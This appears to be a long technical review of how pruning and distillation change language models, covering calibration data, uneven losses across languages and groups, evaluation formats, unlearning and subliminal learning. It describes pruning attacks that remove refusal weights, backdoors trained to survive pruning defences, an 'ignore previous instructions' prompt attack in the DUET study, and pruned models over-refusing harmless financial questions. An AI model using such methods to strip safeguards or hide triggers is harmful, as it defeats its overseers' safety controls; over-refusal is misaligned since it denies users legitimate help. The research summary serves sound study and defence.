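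Real needs are also not independent. Swahili or legal text comes in whole documents, so the effective sample size for it is closer to 128 than to 262,144. A kind of document that makes up 1% of all text would be missing from 28% of these samples. Longer sequences do not reduce that 28%. *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (Kurz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, which only lowers the 0.77 to 0.35.

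A rare behaviour may hardly affect Wanda's scores even when the sample includes it, because Wanda computes each input's norm over the whole sample. An input that equals 10 at one token and 0 elsewhere has a norm of 10, while an input that equals 0.1 at every token has a norm of 51. If the weights on these two inputs are equal, Wanda deletes the one on the rare, strong input first.

Kurz and colleagues found neurons of roughly this kind in Llama-3 8B. Those most specific to one language were active least often but tended to have large outputs. Pruning shifted their activity patterns more than those of neurons that respond to every language.

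### Rare cases and small groups

An early study of uneven losses used image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each pruning level on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Weights pruned | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
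|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5% significance level they used, about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance, so the 68 at the lightest pruning level are weak evidence of a real effect. The 170 at 50% pruning are much harder to attribute to chance, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than a percentage point. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

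Hooker and colleagues also found that, at 90% pruning, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones on about 10% of the test images. Many of these images were hard even for the unpruned network, which classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly. People who inspected such images judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and that 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Some of the apparent forgetting is therefore a change of answer on images that have no clear correct label.

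The evidence is mixed on whether pruned language models lose obscure facts first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to little known. The models remained most accurate on famous subjects until they collapsed, but they usually lost a larger share of their correct answers about those subjects. When ShortGPT removed 5% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about the least-known subjects and 38 to 40% of those about better-known subjects. A second data set showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Some correct answers about obscure subjects may also be easy guesses, which a damaged model can still make.

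More worryingly, mild compression, such as deleting 30% of the weights with Wanda, made 22 to 35% of the previously correct PopQA answers wrong. Accuracy can fall by much less because the compressed model also gets some questions right that the original got wrong. On the questions they newly got wrong, the compressed models' median confidence was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

Pruning can also shift social bias without much change in the overall score. Wu and colleagues measured how often Llama preferred a stereotyped reading of sentences about people's occupations. Removing 15% of the layers raised this preference by about 7 percentage points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women, so the two changes largely cancelled in the overall score. In another pruned version, the preference fell by 53 points in sentences about secretaries, while the average fell by 2. The 53-point drop is a poor estimate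 of a typical shift because its confidence interval runs from 14 to 78, and picking the largest change among dozens of occupations favors changes that are large by chance.

Two pruned models can score the same on the usual measures but differ in how they treat groups of people. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) modifies SparseGPT's objective by adding a term based on pairs of inputs. The new term changes which weights are deleted and how the rest are adjusted. Across nine models, this improved scores on two bias tests without affecting perplexity or task accuracy.

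### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many standard tests are multiple-choice, a format that can be especially misleading about a pruned model. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), He, Sun and colleagues removed eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B without retraining it.

| Test | Full model | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 MLP blocks |
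|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K (maths, written solution) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (writing code) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

The two pruned models differ in size because the attention blocks hold about 0.3 billion parameters and the MLP blocks 1.4 billion. But neither model's multiple-choice average would lead you to expect the scores below it.

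He and colleagues explain the gap by following the damage through three stages: the residual stream vectors, which they call the embedding space, then the logits, then the probabilities. They pruned one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B at a time and measured the cosine similarity between the original and the altered values. Outside the first and last layers, the vectors and logits kept nearly the same direction, while the probabilities changed much more. For small changes, they derive

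KL ≈ V / (2T²)

V is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by each token's original probability, so a change in the logit of a leading candidate matters far more than the same change for an unlikely token. T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax and normally equals 1.

Logits can have a high cosine similarity before and after a removal even when the output changes. In the earlier example, a removal halved the logits 3, 1 and 0. Halving doesn't change their direction, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1, yet the KL divergence is 0.117. The formula gives 0.089 because it is accurate only for small changes. Part of what He and colleagues describe as amplification by the softmax may therefore come from their choice of measure.

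A multiple-choice test uses the output at a single position and compares only a few options, such as the letters A to D. In the prompts He and colleagues examined, these letters were mostly not among the likeliest tokens. Pruning shifted their probabilities less than those of the likeliest tokens, and the most likely option often stayed the same. A pruned model could therefore pass the test even if the word it would write next had changed.

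Each token a model generates becomes part of its input. If each token had a 1% chance of containing an error that ruins the answer, only 13% of 200-token answers would avoid such an error. When eight attention blocks were removed from Qwen, its output was still close to the original model's at the first step but diverged sharply within a few more.

Accumulating errors cannot be the whole explanation, though. Without the eight attention blocks, Mistral kept 75% of its GSM8K score and also 75% of its score on NQ-Open, where answers are only a few words long. A pruned model seems to have difficulty producing an answer, even a short one, without a list of options.

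### Facts, other languages and long reasoning

This difference in format matters for a common claim, that pruning preserves knowledge and mainly harms reasoning. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reached that conclusion after deleting half the weights of two models:

| Model and test | Unpruned | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 61.4 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
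| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 86.7 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 75.6 | 42.6 | 43.2 |

Written reasoning clearly suffered most, but the knowledge score overstates how much the pruned models retained. It uses only multiple-choice tests and measures retention from zero instead of from the level of guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Llama pruned with Wanda kept 66% of its original score but only 43% of its original margin above guessing.

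Kurz and colleagues tested recall with questions that the model had to answer from memory, without options to choose from. They pruned half of Llama-3 8B's weights with several calibration languages and scored the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones. The score fell from 38.3 to between 18.0 and 20.3 in English, from 26.8 to between 4.8 and 10.5 in German, and from 8.9 to at most 3.5 in Arabic. A pruned model can therefore seem to keep most of its knowledge when it only has to recognise the answer, yet be much less able to supply the answer itself.

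Calibrating in the tested language improved text prediction more than factual recall. With SparseGPT, perplexity on Arabic text fell from 34.4 with English calibration to 17.2 with Arabic calibration, but the Arabic recall score rose only from 1.0 to 3.5. In German, recall rose from 9.7 to 10.5, still far below the original model's 26.8. Calibrating in the tested language gave the best result in 26 of 50 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks.

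When von Rad and colleagues pruned models with Wanda, scores on a 14-language version of MMLU did not consistently fall more than scores on the English version. Llama kept 73% of its 14-language score and 66% of its English score, while Qwen kept 90% and 93%. This is the closest comparison between English and other languages in their results. They report that compression harms other languages disproportionately, but their multilingual score gives half its weight to a test of social bias. The larger German and Arabic losses in the recall test suggest that a general penalty for other languages may appear when the model has to write the answer.

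Better calibration text again reduced the damage to reasoning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced web text with maths and science problems, Llama pruned with SparseGPT scored 55 on GSM8K instead of 36.9. The new text included problems from GSM8K's own collection, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of reasoning. The damage also depends on model size, and pruned reasoning models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept only 6 to 25% of their original GSM8K performance.

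### Refusal and other safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this behaviour can depend on a small part of the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied two Llama-2 chat models and found that about 3% of the weights mattered for refusing but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Removing these weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests changed little.

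The measures leave some doubt about what the altered models could still do. All six ordinary tests offer fixed answers, and the safety measure counted any response without typical refusal phrases as a success for the attacker. A model that writes garbled text could therefore keep its ordinary test scores and still be counted as complying with harmful requests. The basic result, that refusal can fail while common test scores hold steady, stands whether or not the models could still write coherent text.

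In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller set of weights with a nearly opposite role, helping the model write harmful answers. Deleting these weights, 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion), made such answers much rarer, even when the researchers had prevented the model from refusing. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, but they refused too often, including on harmless financial questions, and followed instructions less well. Training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, so the deletion had not erased the underlying knowledge.

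Neither set of weights contains the whole mechanism. Orgad and colleagues note that the model collapses if one keeps only the weights they identified. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that a single model has more than one refusal circuit and that these circuits change gradually during safety training. Wei and colleagues found that further training still undermined refusal when they froze the safety-critical weights, possibly because the training created routes around those weights.

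Pruning for efficiency removes far more than 3% of the weights and normally uses web text for calibration. Web text contains few refusals, so weights that matter only for refusing could easily get low importance scores. Whether safety suffers varies by model. Von Rad and colleagues combined resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), refusal of misuse and avoidance of needless refusals into one score, with the unpruned model at 100. With half the weights removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 101 whether pruned with Wanda or SparseGPT, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77 and 78 respectively, even though Qwen kept more of its ability on ordinary tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04.

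Pruning can change which prompts a model refuses. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested a method that chooses what to skip for each batch of inputs. At a pruning ratio of 30%, Llama-2-7B made the same decision to refuse or comply as the unpruned model on only about 60% of prompts. Agreement rose to 74% when the researchers protected channels that are active on harmful prompts.

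A pruned model can also appear safer because it is damaged. Patel and colleagues saw toxicity scores fall at high pruning ratios and suggest that the text may just have become flatter and less coherent. Similar damage might explain why Qwen's safety score was higher, at 89 to 92, under the more restrictive two-in-four pattern, which harmed its other abilities more.

Training can make safety depend less on a few components. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the rest of the model to behave safely without them. The resulting models resisted pruning attacks much better, and they also resisted many attacks that use only prompts. The same training could help models stay safe after ordinary pruning, although resisting a deliberate attack differs from resisting accidental deletion.

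### Deleting dormant neurons on purpose

Rarely active neurons can also hold behaviour that a model's owner would want to remove. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a network to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg examined a simple defence, which is to run the network on clean inputs and delete the neurons that stay dormant. If the backdoor has its own neurons, they should be among the dormant ones.

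An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and concluded that pruning alone was not enough. Pruning followed by further training on clean data worked better, and in some cases reduced the trigger's success rate to zero with a 0.4-point loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They tested image and speech classifiers, which have far fewer legitimate rare behaviours than a language model.

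In a language model, the defence has the same weakness as ordinary calibration. A neuron that responds to a secret trigger and one that responds to Swahili can both be inactive on English text. Deleting every inactive neuron would remove both, but a backdoor spread over many active neurons would survive. Someone who doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that the backdoor is gone, because a million test outputs would probably show no sign of it even if it were still there.

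### Checks that would reveal these losses

Varying the calibration text can expose a problem before anything is deleted. If a part of the model scores low on web text but high on German, code or the model's own written solutions, deleting it will probably harm performance on the text where it scored high. Adding such text is better than dividing a fixed sample among more kinds. When Kurz and colleagues divided 128 sequences among several languages, results often improved in other languages but sometimes got worse in English. A sample needs 299 independently chosen sequences to have a 95% chance of including a kind of document that makes up 1% of all text.

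To detect losses in writing ability, testers should have the pruned model write complete answers, without a list of options, at the lengths people will use. They should record whether each answer is correct and coherent, and whether the model stops. They should also compare its results with the original model's question by question. If, on a test of 100 questions, the pruned model misses 15 that the original got right and gets 12 right that the original missed, accuracy falls by only 3 points although 27 results have changed.

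Comparing the original and pruned models' full output distributions at every position can reveal changes that the tests don't check for. The average KL divergence can miss rare, large changes, because a divergence of 5 at one position in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 to it. The largest values and separate averages for each language, task and group of people are more informative. A large divergence still needs inspection, since it may reflect a harmless shift from one good continuation to another, or even a corrected mistake.

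It is more practical to test for rare but important behaviours by writing inputs that call for them than by waiting for them to turn up in a sample. If 300 varied prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Tests of refusal should include both harmless and harmful requests, and should distinguish sensible refusals from broken text. These tests cover only behaviours that someone has thought of, so they can miss an unknown backdoor or a useful ability that nobody has listed.

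## What does distillation keep of the teacher's internal workings?

Ordinary distillation only trains a student to give the same outputs as its teacher, so the student need not contain any of the teacher's parts, whereas a pruned model is made of parts of the original. Whether the student ends up with the teacher's heads, neurons or hidden abilities depends largely on its starting weights and training text.

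### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual loss. They apply the same temperature T to both models, and a value above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. If P is the teacher's distribution at temperature T and Q is the student's, the loss for one prediction is

loss = T² × KL(P‖Q) + λ × (ordinary loss on the correct answer)

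The ordinary loss uses a temperature of 1 and usually works best with a small weight λ. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the teacher's probabilities, which shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. A language model predicts at every position, so its loss is an average over positions.

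Suppose a teacher assigns logits of 3 to "Paris", 1 to "Lyon" and 0 to "London", and "Paris" is correct. Student A assigns the same logits, while student B swaps the logits for "Lyon" and "London".

| Model | Paris | Lyon | London | Ordinary loss | KL from teacher, T = 1 | T² × KL, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.17 | – | – |
| Student A | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
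| Student B | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 0.17 | 0.072 | 0.182 |

The teacher's probabilities distinguish the two students where the correct answer alone can't, because they also show that "Lyon" is a more sensible mistake than "London". At a temperature of 2, which halves the logits as in the earlier example, student B's error counts two and a half times as much.

At very high temperatures, the loss becomes equivalent to matching the logits, apart from a constant added to all of them. At low temperatures, answers to which the teacher gives very low probability hardly affect the loss, which can help a student too small to learn everything. When Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits into a network with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

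### Why matching outputs does not select components

The distillation loss depends only on the teacher's and student's logits, not on how the models compute them. If the teacher reaches a logit of 3 by adding 1 from one head and 2 from another, a student that writes 3 with a single neuron has the same loss as one that copies both heads. Distillation therefore doesn't test whether a particular teacher head is needed. A dormant backup head is an extreme case, because matching the teacher's outputs doesn't train the student to develop a backup.

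The training text matters because the student sees the teacher's outputs only on that text. But these outputs can contain information about inputs that the text leaves out. In another test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the mistakes occurred because the constant that the student adds to the logit for 3 was too low. Increasing it by 3.5 raised the count to 996, or 98.6%, although the researchers chose this correction using the test images.

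The student could learn about threes from images of other digits because the teacher gave those images different small probabilities of being a 3, perhaps one in a million for one handwritten 2 and one in a billion for another. A calibration sample without threes gives pruning no such information, so a neuron that responds only to threes would look idle. But when the student trained only on sevens and eights, it still got 47.3% of the test images wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

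A teacher model can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, so the student may still learn about a topic that has been removed from the training text.

### Starting from a pruned teacher

A student that starts as a pruned copy of its teacher already has many of the teacher's weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues used this approach at NVIDIA to make the Minitron models, described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). They scored heads, neurons and residual stream dimensions by the size of their activations on 1,024 samples of text, because they judged that gradients would take too much memory and computation. They then removed the lowest-scoring parts and trained the remaining model to match the original's outputs.

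The table shows the results of reducing Nemotron-4 15B from 15.6 billion parameters to about 8 billion and retraining it on about 1.8 billion tokens. The last row shows a model of the same reduced size that started from random weights.

| What they removed | KL divergence from teacher before retraining | After retraining | Loss on new text after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, neurons, heads and stream dimensions | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
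| Neurons, heads and stream dimensions | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| Neurons and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |
| Nothing, random starting weights | 12.27 | 2.34 | 3.953 |

After 1.8 billion tokens of training each, the pruned models had a perplexity of about 8 and the randomly initialized one about 52. The inherited weights give a large head start, but a random start might still catch up with more training, since 1.8 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size.

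The damage immediately after pruning was a poor guide to how good the model would be after retraining. Removing only neurons and heads gave the lowest divergence at first, but removing some stream dimensions as well gave a better retrained model. Muralidharan and colleagues also found that remeasuring importance between rounds of pruning helped at first but made no difference after retraining. This fits the evidence that later training can repair a poor choice of weights to delete. But retraining did not erase the difference between a good and a bad way of averaging activations into a score, and the good one was still ahead after 1.8 billion tokens.

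Distillation repaired the pruned model much better than ordinary training did. With the same total compute, a 4-billion-parameter model pruned and then trained on plain text scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while the distilled version scored significantly higher. Adding the ordinary loss on the correct next token did not help, so the training loss for distillation was the KL divergence alone.

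Minitron 8B was trained on 94 billion tokens and scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for its teacher. Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7.

NVIDIA used a similar method to shrink a 12-billion-parameter model to 9 billion. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA ranked layers by how much removing each one changed the logits, and repeated the ranking after every deletion. The company cut the model from 62 layers to 56 and also removed neurons and stream dimensions. The version without chat training then learned from the teacher's outputs on about 480 billion tokens, 2.4% of the 20 trillion in the teacher's main training run.

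| Test | Teacher, 12B | Student, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths, best of 32 attempts) | 56.7 | 30.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Knowledge in eight other languages | 75.1 | 69.9 |

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* describes the student as comparable to its teacher on most tests. The two performed similarly on school maths, but the student solved only 9 of the 30 competition problems, while the teacher solved 17. The student also lost somewhat more in other languages than in English. So even hundreds of billions of tokens of distillation can leave the uneven losses typical of pruning, though a 30-problem test gives only a rough estimate of their size.

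Other developers have adopted the method. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) used NVIDIA's pruning and distillation tools to compress a Polish language model. NVIDIA does not use distillation for every small model. It says the base version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model, was not distilled. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* (2026) gives the release date as August 11, 2026.

### Comparing GPT-2 with DistilGPT2

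*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internal workings of GPT-2 Small with those of its student DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers instead of 12 and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million. In the main task, the models had to continue a series of numbers embedded in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The logit difference between the correct next number and the last number in the prompt averaged 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student.

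To find a circuit in each model, they replaced components with their average outputs on altered prompts and kept those whose replacement reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. They then compared the heads with similar roles. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Role of the head | In GPT-2 | In DistilGPT2 | Fall when ablated, GPT-2 | Fall when ablated, DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
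| Attends to earlier similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the last position | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Helps to find the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

In all three matched pairs, the GPT-2 head and the DistilGPT2 head have the same number within their layers. Each layer has 12 heads, and the distillation loss doesn't tie a role to a particular one, so the probability of three matches by chance is 1 in 1,728. The numbers probably match because DistilGPT2 started with copies of some of GPT-2's layers. Hugging Face, which made DistilGPT2, built the related DistilBERT this way.

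Haskins and Adams suggest that head 5 in layer 1 disappeared because it was not crucial. They also found no counterpart to the MLP in GPT-2's layer 8, which pushes the answer towards the last number in the prompt, and they interpret its absence as distillation filtering out unhelpful behaviour. But if the student never received layers 1 and 8, training failed to rebuild these components rather than removing them.

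Some of the teacher's components may have merged in the student. The activations of the student's layer 4 MLP resemble those of the teacher's layer 9 and layer 10 MLPs, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is the closest match. The correct answer also becomes readable with the logit lens around these layers. Haskins and Adams conclude that one student MLP performs the functions of two teacher MLPs. This is plausible, but similar activations are weaker evidence than an experiment that swaps the components.

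Their other main conclusion is that the student depends more heavily on fewer components, which could make it less robust. The percentages in the table exaggerate this, because the student starts from a smaller logit difference. Ablating the number-detecting head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 logits in the teacher and 3.3 in the student. For the head that moves the numbers, the drops are nearly the same, at 2.5 in the teacher and 2.7 in the student.

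Averaged over all components, an ablation did about four times as much relative damage in the student as in the teacher. The student has half as many heads and MLPs, so we would expect about twice the damage even if the work were divided the same way. The remaining difference may mean that the student has fewer backups. It may also be typical of any small model, and the study does not include a model of the same size trained without distillation for comparison. Average damage was also larger in the student for two other pairs, by a factor of 2.7 for DistilBERT compared with BERT and 2.6 for a pruned 4-billion-parameter Minitron version of Llama-3.1-8B compared with the original.

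Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score. For each teacher component, they find the most similar student component and multiply their similarity by one minus the difference in their relative importance, then average the results. The pruned Llama pair scored highest, at 0.98, as one might expect if a student keeps what it inherits. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task.

However, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92 on the name-completion task, which the student can't do. The student's average logit difference was −0.29, compared with 3.26 for the teacher, so on average it rated the wrong name as slightly more likely. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77 on the number task. A high score can partly reflect the many components that matter little in either model, since these agree in importance automatically, so it is not evidence that a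 student has kept a working circuit.

### Starting from random weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the student's starting weights in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and an "oracle" model of the same design on only the English. They then distilled the oracle into two students, using the same mixture of English and Korean text for both. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

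Both students learned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, so neither appeared able to handle Korean. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens). They repeated this at ten learning rates and compared the best results at each step. The student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle.

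The two students had the same design, targets and text, so the difference must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. Activations or weights that make no visible difference to the output can still hold an ability that a little training brings back. Repeating the experiment in arithmetic, with an oracle that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division, gave the same result.

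Developers don't normally have such an oracle. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing "unlearning" methods, which train a model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. One method makes the model's predictions on that subject as close to uniform as possible. When used to suppress multiplication and division, it reduced accuracy on those operations from 87% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 88% to 80%. The suppressed ability returned quickly when the model was retrained. If the researchers first distilled the suppressed model into a new network, the ability returned much more slowly with retraining, in some cases almost as slowly as in a model never trained on the subject.

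The quality of the suppression matters. Another unlearning method left arithmetic accuracy at 6.8% on the unwanted operations and 62% on the wanted ones. A student of that model was still harder to retrain than its teacher, but the improvement was smaller. The teacher's outputs may have contained enough information about multiplication and division for the student to partly learn them.

Starting afresh is expensive, because the new student takes as many training steps as the original model did. Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of replacing it, and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO, and it changes each weight to

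new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random value

With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 they are completely random. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value, plus some noise. Larger values of α made the ability harder to recover, but the damage to the model took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% of the compute that such retraining takes and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

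The evidence is weaker for larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used UNDO to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. This made the knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced the two about as well. They suspect that too little training explains the weaker result, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They tested recovery only by retraining, so the abilities might still return by some other route.

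*DUET* (2026) used distillation to make a temporary instruction permanent. The teacher was prompted to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter, and the student learned to do the same without the prompt. When a user told the models to ignore their previous instructions, the teacher's score on questions about the books rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Because this attack uses a prompt, it doesn't show whether the student's weights still contain the knowledge. The experiment with Korean suggests that retraining could recover much more of it than the prompt did, at least if the student started from weights that contained it.

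Distilling into a newly initialized student leaves behind the teacher's unused abilities, whether harmful or useful, which is a disadvantage for someone who wants a cheaper general-purpose model. If the teacher can translate a rare language but its outputs on the training text give no hint of this, the new student can't learn it from the teacher. A student made by pruning the teacher might still have some of the relevant weights.

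### Copying only activations that affect the output

Feature distillation, which also matches the teacher's activations, raises the question of which ones are worth copying. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, argue that an activation matters only through its effect on the output. Their method, Flex-KD, works as follows:

1. For every dimension of the teacher's last hidden layer, it computes the gradient of the output and averages the gradient's absolute value over the training examples.
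2. It keeps as many of the highest-scoring dimensions as the student's layer has. If a teacher with three dimensions has scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, a student with two dimensions copies the first and the third.
3. It pairs each student dimension with a chosen teacher dimension and trains the two to be correlated across examples. Values of 1, 2 and 3 in the teacher and 10, 20 and 30 in the student count as a perfect match, because only the pattern matters.

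To check the scores, Saadi and Wang deleted half of the 1,024 dimensions in versions of GPT-2 Medium trained for three language tests.

| Dimensions deleted | RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | SST-2 (is a review positive?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 88.2 | 94.5 |
| Highest-scoring half | 54.5 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Lowest-scoring half | 68.6 | 88.2 | 94.2 |
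| Random half | 66.4 | 88.0 | 94.3 |

The scores clearly identify dimensions that matter for the first two tests. But deleting a random half of the dimensions also did little harm, so much of the layer is redundant for these tasks. On the reviews, deleting even the highest-scoring half lowered performance by only one point. These results don't show that the low-scoring dimensions are useless for other tasks, because each task had its own teacher and scores.

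Saadi and Wang compared Flex-KD with two ways of copying all the dimensions. The first uses a projector, a trained matrix that translates between layers of different widths. The second uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the examples are to one another in each model, so it doesn't need equal widths. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task and student | Outputs only | All dimensions, projector | All dimensions, CKA | Flex-KD |
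|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 94.21 | 94.01 | 94.65 | 95.09 |
| Film reviews, TinyBERT | 89.58 | 89.39 | 90.13 | 90.60 |
| Average of five language tests, GPT-2 | 81.52 | 81.47 | 81.55 | 82.03 |
| Following instructions, Llama 1.3B | 23.86 | 25.44 | 24.17 | 25.77 |
| Following instructions, GPT-2 | 20.34 | 19.79 | 20.22 | 20.45 |
| Summaries, small BART | 27.40 | 26.70 | 29.20 | 30.45 |

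Flex-KD did best in every comparison, but usually by half a point or less over the better of the two methods that copy everything. Its lead was largest on summaries, where the student's layers were much narrower than the teacher's. With a wider student on the same summaries, Flex-KD's lead over CKA shrank from 1.25 points to 0.13.

Part of Flex-KD's advantage may come from how it compares activations rather than which dimensions it selects. In a separate test on film reviews, TinyBERT reached 90.80% accuracy with the correlation loss and 89.94% when trained to match the exact values of the same kind of selected dimensions. That difference is larger than Flex-KD's lead over CKA in the main comparison. On the five language tests, the projector also used the correlation loss, so the 0.56-point difference there is better evidence for selecting dimensions. The scoring method seems to matter less,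 since scores based on activation size, gradients and integrated gradients gave similar average accuracy on film reviews, with plain gradients slightly ahead.

Training a student to match the teacher's internal activations may add little when the student has most of the teacher's layers. Muralidharan and colleagues found that it did not improve Minitron 8B or 4B, and they recommend it only after removing a large share of the layers.

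## Can a student inherit traits that its training data do not show?

Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise threes without seeing any, but the outputs it copied included a probability for "three". In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect they named subliminal learning, in which a student gained an ability by copying outputs that had no apparent connection to that ability.

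### Learning digits from noise

The experiment uses a small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. It has four steps:

1. The teacher and the student start with the same random weights.
2. The teacher trains on labelled images of handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs change as a side effect, because all the outputs depend on the same hidden layers.
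3. The student trains on images of random noise, learning to match only the teacher's extra outputs.
4. The researchers test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

Cloud and colleagues' student reached an accuracy of over 50%, compared with about 10% for guessing, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora used three extra outputs and measured an average accuracy of 55.3% over 100 repetitions, with single runs ranging from 26.3% to 76.0%.

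Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the controls on a similar network:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same start, but only the extra outputs' own weights train | 8.37% |
| Same start, but only the hidden layers train | 73.11% |

The ability therefore passes through the hidden layers, and in this test it passed only when the two networks started out identical.

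### Why one small step helps

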